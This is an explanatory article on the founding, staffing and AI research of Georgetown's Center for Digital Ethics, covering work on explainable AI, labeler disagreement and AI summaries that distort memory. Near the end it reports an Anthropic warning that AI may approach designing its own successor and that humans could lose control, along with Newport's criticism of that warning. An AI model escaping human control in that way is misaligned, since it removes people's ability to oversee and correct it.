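# Georgetown University's Center for Digital Ethics: its founding, its aims and its place in the Tech and Society Initiative

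## What is the Center for Digital Ethics, and who founded it?

The Center for Digital Ethics (CDE) is a research and teaching center at Georgetown University, a Jesuit university in Washington, D.C. Digital ethics is the study of the moral questions that data, software, networks and artificial intelligence raise, and the Center places its work "at the intersection of computer science, philosophy, and public policy". Georgetown announced the Center in 2021. Laura DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance (roughly, who controls the internet's technical systems and by what rules), became its first director in October 2023. The philosopher Maggie Little was building up Georgetown's work on technology and ethics before the Center existed, and she is sometimes mistakenly credited with founding it. Almost all the evidence on how the Center began comes from Georgetown itself: the provost's blog,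 job advertisements, fundraising pages and the Center's own news.

### The bioethics precedent

Applied ethics uses moral philosophy to address real problems, such as whether a doctor may override a patient's refusal of treatment. Georgetown's reputation in this area rests on bioethics, the ethics of medicine and the life sciences. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics opened there in 1971 under André Hellegers, a Dutch-born professor of obstetrics and gynecology. Hellegers thought that new medical technology raised questions about reproduction, human experimentation and the end of life that no single discipline could answer. According to Georgetown University Library's *The Kennedy Institute of Ethics*, he wanted "ethicists, doctors, scientists, and demographers to really talk to each other".

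The Institute then gradually built the resources that bioethics needed as a field. In 1973 it formally established the world's first bioethics library, because writing on the subject was scattered across philosophy, theology, law and medicine and was hard to find. A bibliography followed, then an encyclopedia with more than 300 terms and topics, and in 1978 an electronic database. From 1975 the Institute also ran a yearly intensive course, at first for health care professionals and later also for philosophers, policy makers and hospital chaplains. Two of its scholars, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook that approaches hard cases through four principles: respect for autonomy (people's right to decide for themselves), beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice.

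The Kennedy Institute of Ethics' *Mission* is about right in saying that the Institute's founding scholars "helped invent" bioethics. Robert Groves, who as provost was Georgetown's chief academic officer, was too generous when he called the Institute "the very fount of the creation of bioethics" in *$10.5M gift supports efforts to prepare ethical technologists and policymakers*, a university fundraising article. *Bioethics Centers*, an encyclopedia entry, treats both the Institute and the Hastings Center as crucial to the new field, but gives first place to Hastings, which the philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychoanalyst Willard Gaylin founded near New York in 1969. Reich (1995), in *The Word "Bioethics"*, describes a "bilocated birth" in 1970 and 1971, with Hellegers at Georgetown and Van Rensselaer Potter at the University of Wisconsin, and finds that Georgetown's understanding of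 the word became the more widely accepted one. Warren Reich edited the Institute's encyclopedia, so he is not entirely disinterested, but the claim that Georgetown helped invent the field is safe.

The Hastings Center stayed independent for fear that a university's departments would narrow its outlook, while the Kennedy Institute set up faculty chairs and a degree program with Georgetown's philosophy department. When Georgetown planned a center for digital ethics fifty years later, it again chose professorships in ordinary departments and a close link to degree programs.

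### Groves's case for a new field

Groves argued publicly for a digital counterpart, though by his account the idea began with graduates. In Georgetown University's *Tech and Society Week*, a spring 2022 post on the provost's blog, he recalled conversations about six years earlier with alumni at information and data companies. They said that their employers were inventing new features "without a useful set of ethical frameworks" and spent too little time thinking about possible harms. The alumni, he wrote, reminded Georgetown of what the Kennedy Institute had done for medicine. Faculty members responded in 2019 by forming the Tech and Society Initiative, a network of the university's technology centers, which the Center for Digital Ethics later joined.

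Groves had set out some of the reasoning in an earlier post, Georgetown University's *Infusing Ethics into Computer Science Education*. Groves traced the problem behind complaints about slow regulation to a lack of norms, the unwritten standards that guide behavior. A society needs norms before it can write rules, and internet platforms let people affect one another in ways for which nobody has articulated any. A rumor that once stayed between friends can now reach everyone at once. A program that decides where to send police makes any existing bias in policing worse if its designers rely on arrest data. On this view, the first task is to work out the norms, and ethicists had already done something similar for medicine.

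Georgetown University's *A Center on Digital Ethics*, the post in which Groves announced the Center, extends the argument to personal data. He asked what the owners of large data collections owe to the people in them, how society can keep algorithms from spreading inequality, and who gets to decide which uses of personal data serve the common good. He rejected destroying all personal data, because society would lose the benefits of using them, and opening all the data to everyone, because that would expose people to serious harm. Anything in between requires weighing privacy against benefit, and Groves wanted computer scientists, lawyers, statisticians, social scientists and philosophers to do this together in a shared space. They were to produce theory, course material and practical guidance, much as the Kennedy Institute had.

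Groves also hoped for a new profession, and imagined a day when organizations "would routinely have digital ethicists", as hospitals have bioethicists. Piccini (2023), in *Finding the 'right and good healing acts'*, describes a bioethicist's work. A patient in critical condition insists on going home, even after her physician tells her that she will die within a week or two if she does. The care team calls in Claudia Sotomayor, who heads the ethics consultation service at Georgetown's Pellegrino Center for Clinical Bioethics. Sotomayor begins by listening, without an agenda of her own. A digital ethicist would presumably do something similar for a team about to release a product.

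Groves did not argue for the comparison in any detail, though it is attractive. A hospital ethicist usually has one patient, a known decision and colleagues who have asked for help. A change to a large platform affects millions of people who are not present, and the company may stand to gain or lose money depending on the decision. Groves knew the scale, having written about platforms that reach billions of people, but he did not explain why companies would hire such advisers or listen to them. The precedent also suggests that progress would be slow. *Bioethics Centers* records more than sixty master's programs in bioethics in 2003, over thirty years after the first centers opened.

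### From announcement to first director

Groves's announcement is undated, but it most likely comes from autumn 2021, because he used it to launch a search for three new professors and Georgetown opened the advertisements for those posts on 12 November 2021. In one of those advertisements, Georgetown University's *Assistant Professor* (2021), the university wrote that it "is launching a new Center for Digital Ethics". In another undated post from about this time, Georgetown University's *A Network for Practical Ethics*, Groves wrote that Georgetown was "moving ahead to establish" the Center. He listed four ethics centers that would work together and named the people leading three of them, but named no one for the Center for Digital Ethics.

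Money arrived in the new year. In January 2022 Georgetown announced a gift of $10.5 million from an anonymous alumna and her husband. It had three parts:

- $5 million for an endowed chair in Technology, Ethics, and Society, a professorship in the College of Arts & Sciences
- $5 million for an endowed scholarship fund
- $500,000 for Ethics Lab, Little's team of philosophers and designers, to help develop new undergraduate programs and deliver five courses

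None of this money went to the Center by name, but the chair connects the gift to the Center. Georgetown University said at the time that the chair's holder would join two other new appointees, funded by other donors, "to form a graduate research unit", and the Center's search was also meant to fill three posts.

Georgetown University's accounts of who gave the $500,000 seem to differ. *Technology, Ethics, and Society Program*, a 2026 fundraising report, credits the launch of the undergraduate programs to a gift of that size from an anonymous "alumnus" who is a Silicon Valley technology executive. *Leading the conversation on technology, ethics, and society*, from April 2026, again credits the alumna and her husband with the whole $10.5 million. Both accounts probably refer to the same money, since the amount, purpose and timing match and people often write "alumnus" for a graduate of either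 sex. But the fundraising report doesn't mention a couple or a larger gift, so it is possible that a second donor gave the same sum.

Georgetown filled the new chair in July 2022 with DeNardis, who came from American University. The advertisement for her post, Georgetown University's *Chair, Technology, Ethics and Society* (2021), included an inaugural term as director of the undergraduate program and a secondary appointment in the Center, but did not mention running the Center. She initially held similar roles and was not the Center's director. A biography from this period, Quello Center's *Laura DeNardis*, lists her as director of the undergraduate program and research professor in the Center.

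The promotion came the following year, when the Center for Digital Ethics reported that the provost's office had appointed DeNardis "inaugural director". The Center's *All News and Announcements* dates that notice to 23 October 2023.

Georgetown seems never to have announced who was in charge of the Center during the fifteen months between DeNardis's arrival and her appointment as director. The oldest notices in the Center for Digital Ethics' *All News and Announcements* name no earlier director, acting or otherwise. In Georgetown University's *Laura DeNardis Named Director of the Center for Digital Ethics*, the College mentioned no predecessor and described DeNardis's previous position there as research professor. The Center was already active before her appointment. It took part in Georgetown's Tech & Society Week in spring 2023, and three of its faculty members spoke on an AI panel that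 April. Perhaps DeNardis organized this work as holder of the new chair, or perhaps the provost's office did so with the professors who had led the search, but both are guesses.

### Little, DeNardis and the question of credit

Little came to technology from bioethics. She is a philosopher with degrees from Oxford and Berkeley, and has worked on reproduction, clinical research, the structure of moral theory and, more recently, data ethics. She used to direct the Kennedy Institute, where she oversaw the launch of a free online introduction to bioethics in 2014. Ethics Lab's *Maggie Little* also lists her as the founder and director of Ethics Lab and a founding co-chair of the Tech and Society Initiative.

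Ethics Lab developed within the Kennedy Institute and is separate from the Center. It mainly works by adding ethics to courses students already take, so that computer science students meet moral questions in their major and not only in philosophy electives. In fall 2019, for example, the Lab helped Mark Maloof, who teaches Georgetown's introduction to AI, plan and run a class session in which students picked an AI tool and worked out its aims and its good and bad effects. Little and the computer scientist Nitin Vaidya had led Georgetown in winning a Mozilla Foundation grant that supported this kind of work.

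The Lab also offered its own courses, and Little said that early ones such as Social Media and Divided Democracy were always oversubscribed. She cited that demand as a reason for creating the undergraduate programs in technology and ethics, which began in fall 2022. The Hoya (2022), Georgetown's student newspaper, reported that Meg Leta Jones, a professor in the Communication, Culture and Technology program, also helped design them.

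By the time Groves announced the Center, Little had helped start the network it would join and was running the Lab, which taught much of the Center's subject. She had also spoken of Georgetown helping to "found the field of digital ethics", a line that Ethics Lab displays beside her name. Readers could easily mistake this for a statement about founding the Center. In 2024, the Center for Digital Ethics' *People* listed DeNardis, Jones, the computer scientist Cal Newport and Will Fleisher, an assistant professor, as "Founding Faculty". It listed Little among the affiliate faculty, professors with their main posts elsewhere in the university, as does a later version.

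DeNardis has a quite different background. She studied engineering at Dartmouth and Cornell, earned a doctorate in science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, and later became executive director of the Yale Information Society Project and research director of the Global Commission on Internet Governance. At American University she was faculty director of the Internet Governance Lab and spent two years as interim dean of the School of Communication. Her books include *The Global War for Internet Governance* (2014) and *The Internet in Everything* (2020). Georgetown put someone who studies power over technical infrastructure in charge of its new ethics center, although the Kennedy Institute's tradition might have suggested a moral philosopher.

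Of the people Georgetown names, Groves has the best claim to have started the Center. He announced it, argued for it and opened the search for its professors. But he credited the idea to "a set of faculty" he did not name, and Little may well have been one of them. DeNardis was the first to direct the Center, but she cannot have originated it, since Georgetown was advertising jobs there eight months before she came. When the university wrote in 2026 that DeNardis and her colleagues in the undergraduate programs had "launched" the Center, it must have meant that they got it running.

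The same looseness explains why sources differ on the founding date. In November 2021, Georgetown said it was "launching" the Center, and Groves wrote that it "is forming now" shortly before an event in April 2022. In July 2022, the College wrote in Georgetown University's *Renowned Scholar of Internet Governance, Laura DeNardis, Joins Georgetown* that DeNardis was joining a "newly launched" center, while the Center for Digital Ethics itself wrote that she "will help start" it. As late as May 2023, Groves described the launch in Georgetown University's *KGI* as having happened "just recently". The Center later gave 2022 as the year it was established, and that is the sensible date to use because its first endowed professor arrived that year. The title "founding director" suggests 2023 only because DeNardis received it then.

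## What did the Center set out to do, and who belongs to it?

Groves's announcement included a rough plan of work for the Center. The professors who arrived over the next few years changed the plan a good deal, and the Center now focuses less on personal data and more on who designs and governs technology.

### Groves's plan

In Georgetown University's announcement, Groves posed questions for the companies and agencies that hold personal data, and also for everyone else. He asked whether people have a civic duty to let others use their data for the common good, and what the users of a platform owe one another.

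Groves raised the question of civic duty without taking a side. It is probably the hardest part of the trade-off he described between destroying all personal data and opening all of it. Phone location records, for example, could help a health department see how a disease moves between cities, but they could also show an employer which clinic a worker visited. Any rule between deleting the records and publishing them has to settle whether phone owners can refuse to share them. Letting them refuse may distort the health department's picture, because the people who refuse may differ from those who agree, but requiring them to share takes away some of their privacy.

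He suggested four areas that the Center might focus on:

- **Privacy and data for the common good:** advice to governments, businesses and nonprofits on protecting privacy, and evidence-based guidelines for people who write rules on sharing data
- **AI, equity and human autonomy:** research on how the design of AI can improve the fair treatment of different groups
- **Building the field of digital ethics:** work on the field's theory by philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists
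- **Tracking public attitudes and behavior:** studies of the norms that diverse populations are forming as they use technology

The last area follows from Groves's view that a society needs norms before it can write rules, which means somebody has to find out what norms people have. The second area is narrower than its title suggests, because Groves described only fairness and didn't say what the Center would do about autonomy.

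*Ideas, Pedagogy and Community*, an early program page from Georgetown's Center for Digital Ethics, lists plans for a fellows program open to people from any industry, fellowships for students in residence, internships in federal and private organizations, and executive education. It also describes a conference for experts, policymakers and business leaders as both annual and "biannual", so the intended schedule is unclear. The page includes yearly training for congressional staff, but that program belonged to a technology policy institute at Georgetown's law school.

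The Center also wanted an advisory group of industry leaders from around the world, who would help build guidelines and models for ethical behavior and respond quickly to new problems. It did not explain who would have the final say over the guidelines, which matters when the people helping write them run the companies concerned.

### A turn toward design and governance

DeNardis described the mission differently when she became director in 2023, telling Georgetown University that the Center aimed to "influence the design and governance decisions that will shape human experience". She said digital technology had moved off screens and into physical things such as heart devices and environmental sensors, so the stakes included human safety, critical infrastructure and the food supply as well as speech, economic growth and privacy. In a statement for the Center, she also listed democracy, the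 environment, national security and human rights among the stakes.

Groves mostly started from data about a person and asked what people owe one another when they use it. DeNardis, a scholar of internet governance, starts from the technical system and asks who decides how it works. With a wireless pacemaker, Groves would ask who may see the patient's heart data and whether researchers may use it, while DeNardis would ask whether the device should accept wireless commands at all and, if so, who sets the security standard.

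Georgetown's job advertisements moved in a similar direction. *Multiple Faculty Positions in Support of Georgetown’s Interdisciplinary Initiatives in Technology* (2021) called for research on fairness and bias, disability, privacy, racial justice, gender and sexuality, and environmental justice. *Professor and McDevitt Chair in Computer Science, Ethics, and Society* (2023), which advertised a further post at the Center, listed cybersecurity ethics first, followed by data privacy, AI and society, and algorithmic bias. The comparison is imperfect because the later advertisement was for one computer scientist, while the earlier one was open to almost any discipline. The later advertisement also still included fairness, in the form of algorithmic bias.

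The menu on the Center's faculty profile *Cal Newport* lists five current research programs: AI ethics, cybersecurity ethics, technology governance, digital wellbeing and family tech ethics. Of Groves's four areas, only AI still has its own heading. Building the field remains a general aim on the Center's home page, and privacy presumably comes under cybersecurity or governance. No current program clearly covers tracking public attitudes.

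DeNardis's most recent mission statement is too broad to settle the Center's priorities. In Georgetown Center for Digital Ethics' *About Us*, she says the mission is to "frame the terms, design the systems, critique the contours", among other things. The five programs are a better guide, and they fit the interests of the Center's five leading professors rather well. Amanda Phillips, an English professor at Georgetown who was helping to plan the undergraduate programs, had expected something like this. In *Cluster Hire*, an email to a scholars' mailing list, Phillips (2021) wrote that the Center was "still very much figuring out its identity" and that the new hires would probably set the tone.

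### One search for three professors

Georgetown recruited those professors through a cluster hire, a single search that fills several related posts across departments. Two of the three posts were endowed chairs for senior scholars, and the third was an assistant professorship. All three came with tenure or could lead to it. Applicants could apply for any post that suited them. A committee oversaw the search, with members from computer science, philosophy, law, mathematics and statistics, data sciences, and the Communication, Culture and Technology program.

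Each new professor would have a main appointment in a department, their "tenure home", and a second one as a research professor in the Center. The Center could then recruit established scholars without becoming a department itself, but it has to share even its own professors with other parts of the university. All three professors would also teach in the new undergraduate programs.

The chair in Technology, Ethics, and Society, which went to DeNardis, was open to scholars from any discipline. According to Georgetown University, her professorship was in Communication, Culture and Technology, a graduate program on how technology and culture change each other.

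Will Fleisher almost certainly filled the assistant professorship, although Georgetown's welcome notice did not link him to the advertisement. His CV lists two Georgetown appointments dated August 2022, assistant professor of philosophy and research assistant professor in the Center, which is the combination Georgetown had advertised. Georgetown University's *College Welcomes Innovative Class of New Faculty for 2022-2023 Year* (2022) records that Brienne Adams, who studies Black fan communities on social media, arrived at the same time. But Adams joined African American Studies and appears in the Center's later lists only as an affiliate.

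### The McDevitt chair moves to computer science

The third post, the McDevitt Chair, took much longer to fill. It seems to have begun as a job for a philosopher, before the Center existed.

In March 2020, Georgetown's philosophy department advertised for a full professor to start building its faculty in digital ethics. The notice, Georgetown University's *Professor and McDevitt Chair in Digital Ethics*, listed Maggie Little as the contact. The department was open to candidates from outside academia with deep professional experience, and it expected the new professor to help lead the Tech and Society Initiative. The notice did not mention a Center for Digital Ethics.

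Georgetown University's *Professor & McDevitt Chair in Digital Ethics* contains the same text, with a 2022 copyright line from a recruitment agency. The agency was probably recirculating the old advertisement rather than announcing a new search, because the text still describes the Tech and Society Initiative, founded in 2019, as "newly launched".

In November 2021, Georgetown opened the McDevitt Chair to computer scientists as well as philosophers and made it part of the cluster hire (Georgetown University, *McDevitt Chair*, 2021). When it searched again in August 2023, it wanted only a computer scientist and had renamed the post the McDevitt Chair in Computer Science, Ethics, and Society.

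The philosophy version of the chair in digital ethics was most likely never filled. In September 2026, Georgetown University's *Faculty & Instructors* listed nobody in the philosophy department with such a chair. The department's only McDevitt professor was John Greco, who works mainly on the theory of knowledge, the theory of action and the philosophy of religion.

Georgetown has many McDevitt chairs, which makes it harder to prove that it moved the same post from one department to the other. The chairs are named after Robert McDevitt, an alumnus who ran a funeral home business and inherited IBM stock from his mother. He left the university $75 million, partly for professorships that reflected his Catholic faith and his interest in science and technology, according to Georgetown University's *McDevitt Chair in Physics*. In an article about another new chair, the university named three McDevitt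 professors in computer science alone. Georgetown could have funded the two digital ethics posts separately, but the sequence of advertisements suggests that it more likely moved one chair between departments.

Yoshi Kohno took up the chair on 1 August 2025, according to Georgetown University's *Trailblazing Computer Scientist and Educator Yoshi Kohno Joins Georgetown*. The cluster search had opened nearly four years earlier. He came from the University of Washington and specializes in computer security and privacy, including the security of voting machines, cars and medical devices. In 2008 he and his colleagues published what he calls the first academic security analysis of a real wireless implantable medical device, so he had long worked on the kind of technology DeNardis wanted the Center to address.

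Georgetown first looked for a senior scholar to build up digital ethics within philosophy, but it ended up with a senior computer scientist, Kohno, and a junior philosopher. Kohno has used moral philosophy to examine dilemmas in security research, and in spring 2026 he taught a new Georgetown course on computer security ethics. The Center's own research staff still has no senior philosopher, which matters for an ethics center.

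### Leaders and affiliates

The Center's four founding faculty work in quite different fields:

- **Laura DeNardis** studies internet governance and is writing a book about living with authenticity in an artificial world.
- **Will Fleisher** works on the theory of knowledge and the ethics of AI, including what makes an algorithm fair and whether people can understand why an AI system produced a particular result.
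- **Meg Leta Jones** studies technology law and policy, and has written with Newport about proposed child safety legislation for the internet.
- **Cal Newport** is a computer scientist who, according to Dartmouth's *Cal Newport '04*, works on the theory of distributed systems, in which separate computers have to coordinate. Most readers know him for popular books such as *Deep Work* and *Digital Minimalism*.

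Jones and Newport already worked at Georgetown when the Center began, so "founding" does not mean that the Center hired them. By August 2025 the Center was calling the same four people "Faculty Leaders", and by December it had added a fifth, Kohno.

The affiliate faculty grew from 16 in September 2024 to 18 in August 2026. Nobody left, and Adams and Madhavi Sunder, a professor of intellectual property law, joined.

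| Field | 2024 | 2026 | Affiliates in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7 | 7 | Mark Maloof, Kobbi Nissim, Elissa Redmiles, Micah Sherr, Lisa Singh, Nitin Vaidya, Grace Yang |
| Computer science and law | 1 | 1 | Matt Blaze |
| Law | 4 | 5 | Anupam Chander, Julie Cohen, Amanda Levendowski, Paul Ohm, Madhavi Sunder |
| Humanities | 2 | 3 | Brienne Adams (Black Studies), Maggie Little (philosophy), Seth Perlow (English) |
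| International affairs | 2 | 2 | Dewey Murdick, Rajesh Veeraraghavan |

Of the 23 professors in the August 2026 list, including the leaders, ten hold posts in computer science and only two, Fleisher and Little, hold posts in philosophy. Philosophy's share is small for a center that places itself where computer science, philosophy and public policy meet. Nobody is listed with a post in statistics, sociology, psychology or anthropology, although Georgetown had invited applications from all four fields. This may be one reason Groves's plan to track public attitudes faded.

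Affiliation with the Center for Digital Ethics is separate from employment there. DeNardis, Fleisher and Kohno have research appointments at the Center, but it lists no such appointments for its affiliates, and it doesn't describe their duties or say how much time they give it. Georgetown's 2023 advertisement for a teaching post in technology ethics, *Assistant Teaching Professor of Communications, Culture, and Technology*, said the successful candidate "may also have an affiliation" with Ethics Lab or the Center, depending on the person's interests.

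Affiliates' publications and prizes are not automatically the Center's achievements, even though some affiliates may do a great deal for it. The Center's own news makes the two easy to confuse. The Center's *Announcements* includes the search for the McDevitt Chair alongside Blaze's lifetime achievement award from USENIX, a computing association. It also includes the news that the technology researcher danah boyd was joining Georgetown, although boyd is not in any of the Center's faculty lists from 2024 to 2026.

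In 2024 the Center also listed two administrators, both shared with other units. Maria Maisto handled communications for all four units of the Emergent Ethics Network, and Beau Rowland managed operations for the Center and two other technology institutes. Groves had recommended such sharing in his Georgetown University post about the network, so that the centers could spend more on programs and less on support. By August 2026, Claire McCrea, an operations associate, had replaced Rowland on the list. No other unit appears beside McCrea's name, so McCrea may be the first administrator to work only for the Center.

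## What has the Center done on AI?

The Center's professors have published a fair amount on AI since 2022, and the Center has hosted regular talks. Much of the research would probably have happened without the Center, because it began before the Center existed or because someone else paid for it.

### The research programs

The Center's *Research Programs* promises four areas and then lists five, probably because the Center added family tech ethics later:

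- **Cybersecurity ethics:** cybersecurity as a human rights issue that also affects democracy, national security and the economy
- **AI ethics:** the benefits of AI and its threat to justice and democracy
- **Technology governance:** limits on technology that reflect democratic values and human rights
- **Digital wellbeing:** the effects of digital life on relationships, society and health
- **Family tech ethics:** safety, privacy, parental rights and the care of aging relatives

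In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Ethics*, the Center warns that AI systems can discriminate against marginalized groups, entrench existing hierarchies, weaken workers' power and livelihoods, and make society's systems harder to understand. It aims to find out what it would take to use AI "justly and legitimately in a democratic society". Among the publications it lists, Will Fleisher's work addresses opaque systems and Amanda Levendowski's addresses bias, but no title is about workers.

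Levendowski's main article on AI dates from 2018, well before the Center was founded. Developers need large amounts of text and images to train AI, and copyright protects much of what they would like to use. Levendowski argued that this leads them to use material that is legally safe but often biased, and that fair use, the American rule allowing some copying without permission, could give them access to better data.

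### Fleisher on explaining black boxes

When a bank's AI system turns down a loan application, even its developers may be unable to say why, because the system learned from examples and combines an enormous number of small calculations. Computer scientists call such a system a black box. Some have built simpler programs that approximate a black box and report which facts mattered most to its decision. Fleisher (2022) asks in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* whether such a report can give people real understanding.

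His main example is a method called LIME. It makes many slightly altered copies of the rejected application, changing the salary in one and the total debt in another, and runs them through the bank's system. It then fits a simple formula to the results, roughly a weighted sum of salary, debt and credit score. The copies closest to the original count most in this fit. The size of each weight shows how much that fact mattered. In one case, LIME showed that a program that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies was relying on snow in the background.

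Critics call such explanations "fool's gold" because LIME's formula works quite differently from the black box and sometimes gives a different answer. They say it offers only a rationalization, like the respectable reason a manager thinks up for a decision made on other grounds. Fleisher accepts both facts, and points out that a simple formula that always matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary. But he argues that a model can give people significant understanding without working the same way as its target or matching it perfectly.

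His argument rests on how scientists use models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure (P), volume (V), quantity (n) and temperature (T) through a constant (R). It describes a gas whose molecules exert no forces on one another, and no such gas exists. Philosophers call this kind of deliberate falsehood an idealization. The van der Waals equation accounts for the forces between molecules and is more accurate, but a student who learns the simpler law still understands something about gases.

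Fleisher finds three benefits of idealization in LIME:

- **Simplicity:** a person could work through LIME's formula with pen and paper.
- **Flagging what doesn't matter:** the gas law sets the forces between molecules to zero, which tells a competent user that they make little difference in ordinary conditions. LIME grays out the parts of a photograph that had little effect.
- **Focus on one pattern:** biologists explain why vampire bats share food with a model in which the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually. Those assumptions isolate the long-run payoff of sharing. LIME ignores drastic changes to a loan application because an applicant can more easily act on small ones.

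This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks these methods can't work in principle, but it helps the loan applicant less. Physicists know fairly well when the ideal gas law breaks down, while an applicant with a LIME report usually can't tell whether it is reliable in their case. Fleisher admits that LIME and a rival method, SHAP, can disagree about which features mattered most, and that successful uses may be rare at present. In the abstract for a 2023 talk, *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization*, he called such disagreement one of the biggest problems for the field. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, also starts from the role of idealization in science and tries to separate useful simplifications from deceptive explanations, which Fleisher's argument does not do.

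A deeper disagreement is about what the bank owes the applicant. Fleisher thinks the bank must give the reason that drove the decision, so it fails the applicant if it blames a low income when the system relied on something else. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) argues instead that people can trust a model that nobody can explain as long as good reasons support its decisions. Fleisher's standard seems better for catching discrimination, because a system that penalizes applicants for their race could still reject many people whose low income would have justified a refusal.

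According to his CV, Fleisher presented this paper at a conference in Jamaica in August 2021, before Georgetown had advertised his job. The Center can reasonably list the paper as its professor's work, but it did not contribute to the idea.

### Disagreement in the making of AI

Fleisher's more recent work is about the people who help build AI systems. Developers often pay people to label online comments as hateful or harmless, and commonly settle disagreements by majority vote. If four labelers see nothing wrong with a comment and a fifth recognizes a slur, the comment goes into the training data as harmless, with no record of the objection.

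In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) use the term "perspectival homogenization" for cases where some part of the development process wrongly excludes or weakens relevant disagreement. The result can be both inaccurate and unfair, as when a system marks harmless posts in African American English as toxic. They argue that disagreement matters even for questions with a correct answer, because a dissenter may know something the majority doesn't. Many developers assume it matters only for subjective or political questions. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that recruiting by demographics alone isn't enough, because belonging to a group doesn't guarantee the knowledge that members can gain from their experience.

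They advise developers to decide before a task whether disagreement would help and whose views they need. During the task, developers can ask people for their reasons as well as their verdicts, and control who sees whose opinions. Afterwards they should document the disagreement. This advice is sensible, but it depends heavily on judging which disagreement is relevant. A careless labeler also disagrees with the majority, and it takes time and money to distinguish that person from the one who spotted the slur. The paper provides a framework for the decision but doesn't test how well it works.

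Sina Fazelpour works at Northeastern University, where Fleisher was a postdoctoral fellow until 2022, so their collaboration may have come more from Northeastern than from the Center. A 2025 paper on making disease prediction fairer is closer to the mix of disciplines Groves wanted. Its eight authors include Fleisher and L. Singh, who is almost certainly the computer scientist Lisa Singh, one of the Center's affiliates.

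### AI summaries and human memory

Some American police departments use software that turns the sound from an officer's body camera into a first draft of the police report. Departments can say that an officer checks the draft, but this assumes that reading it doesn't change what the officer remembers. Mattea Sim of Georgetown, Yael Eiger of the University of Washington and Kohno tested that assumption in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026).

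They began by checking how often AI summaries go wrong. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), they used two short animated clips of a red car hitting a pedestrian at an intersection. The clips were nearly identical, but one showed a stop sign and the other a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarized both clips five times, with instructions to be factual and invent nothing. Each of the 20 summaries contained between seven and 21 mistakes, and 60 percent added things that weren't in the clip. Nineteen didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

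Twenty summaries of two cartoonish clips can't establish a general error rate. Flash-Lite is also a lightweight model from 2025, so the best systems may do much better. But the task was so easy that missing the collision is a remarkable failure.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 331 people, 328 of whom passed the attention checks. Participants watched one of the clips. One or two days later they read a summary and took a test of 12 questions, each with two possible answers. The important question was which sign the car had approached:

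| Summary | Participants who chose the correct sign |
|---|---|
| Accurate | 83.6% |
| Misleading | 44.8% |

Participants remembered other details well, and 96.6 percent correctly recalled whether it was day or night. The design closely follows a 1978 study in which the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and two colleagues showed people slides of an accident and then gave some of them false information about the sign. An earlier MIT Media Lab paper, *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, describes an experiment in which a chatbot altered witnesses' testimony by asking misleading questions. Sim, Eiger and Kohno show that a summary can have a similar effect without any questioning.

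The study's experiment tested a swapped road sign, which the researchers edited into the summaries themselves, whereas the most striking machine error was leaving out the collision. A person who watched a car hit someone might well remember it even after reading a summary that left it out. It is also unclear how many participants formed a new memory. Some may have remembered the right sign but trusted the text over their own memory, and others may have guessed, since 44.8 percent is close to what guessing would produce. If an officer signs a false police report, though, the harm is much the same whether or not the officer's memory changed.

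Warning people that AI wrote the text doesn't seem to help. SUN MEDIA, a Taiwanese news outlet, reported in September 2026 that the effect was the same when participants knew the summary came from AI, regardless of how familiar they were with AI or how much they trusted it. Officers might do better to write down what they saw before reading the software's draft.

Of this research, the memory study is the most likely to have resulted from the Center's hiring, because Kohno published it a year after he arrived. But his co-author Eiger is at Kohno's former university, so some of the groundwork may have been done there.

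### Companion robots

DeNardis and the law professor Anupam Chander, a Center affiliate, lead a project with Kyoto University on companion robots. Georgetown Law's *Governance of Companion Robots* defines these as AI-driven physical devices that "directly engage human emotions, cognition and behavior". A robot pet for a lonely older person would be an example. The project combines legal and policy questions with surveys and functional MRI, a brain scan that tracks changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity.

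The methods could complement each other, since a survey records what people say about a robot, while a scan might show a response they don't notice or would rather not admit. Neither method can settle how governments should regulate the robots. If scans showed that people respond to a robot much as they do to a friend, a regulator could take this as evidence that the robot comforts people or that its maker can exploit them.

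The researchers were due to present results at a Georgetown panel on 23 March 2026, but the announcement includes no findings. The project fits the Center's interests well, and the Center's director leads it, but the Tech & Public Policy program at Georgetown's McCourt School of Public Policy funded it.

### Newport and the argument over hype

Cal Newport has reached a wider audience than his colleagues by writing about AI in the press. In a June 2026 essay for The New York Times, he criticized a report in which the AI company Anthropic said that AI might be getting closer to designing its own successor and warned that humans could lose control. *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026), an admiring post on the blog Observational Epidemiology, quotes him calling the report "a classic of the form". In *Dear AI Companies*, an episode of his podcast, Newport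 calls such warnings "doom trolling" and tells AI companies to stop.

He returned to the subject in the Times on 5 September with "How Scared Should We Be of AI Right Now?", which the Center for Digital Ethics described as an essay about the rhetoric around AI.

Newport is right to be suspicious of Anthropic's incentives, because a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its power. But Anthropic could benefit from the attention and still be right about where the technology is going. Its motives are no evidence either way, so a critic who wants to rebut the warning has to show that AI is not getting better at building AI.

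Fleisher has been working on a related problem and presented a paper called "Inductive Risk of AI Hype" in Montreal in June 2026. Inductive risk is the risk of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence, and many philosophers think people should demand more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. With AI, both accepting false claims and rejecting true ones can do harm. A hospital that believes an inflated claim may buy a useless diagnostic tool, while a government that dismisses a true warning may be unprepared.

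The Center has also invited harsher critics of the technology industry, who seem to be well represented among its speakers. On 27 April 2026 it hosted Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who spoke about *The AI Con*, their book on resisting the industry's hype. In 2024 it held talks on *Data Grab* and *The Tech Coup: How to Save Democracy from Silicon Valley*.

### Workshops, a series and a forum

The Center's clearest contribution to research on digital ethics is a yearly workshop with the University of Pennsylvania that might not have taken place without the Center's support. Fleisher has organized it with Brian Berkey since 2023. PhilEvents' *4th Annual Penn-Georgetown Digital Ethics Workshop* lists the latest one for 3 and 4 April 2026 in Philadelphia, with the Center as its sponsor.

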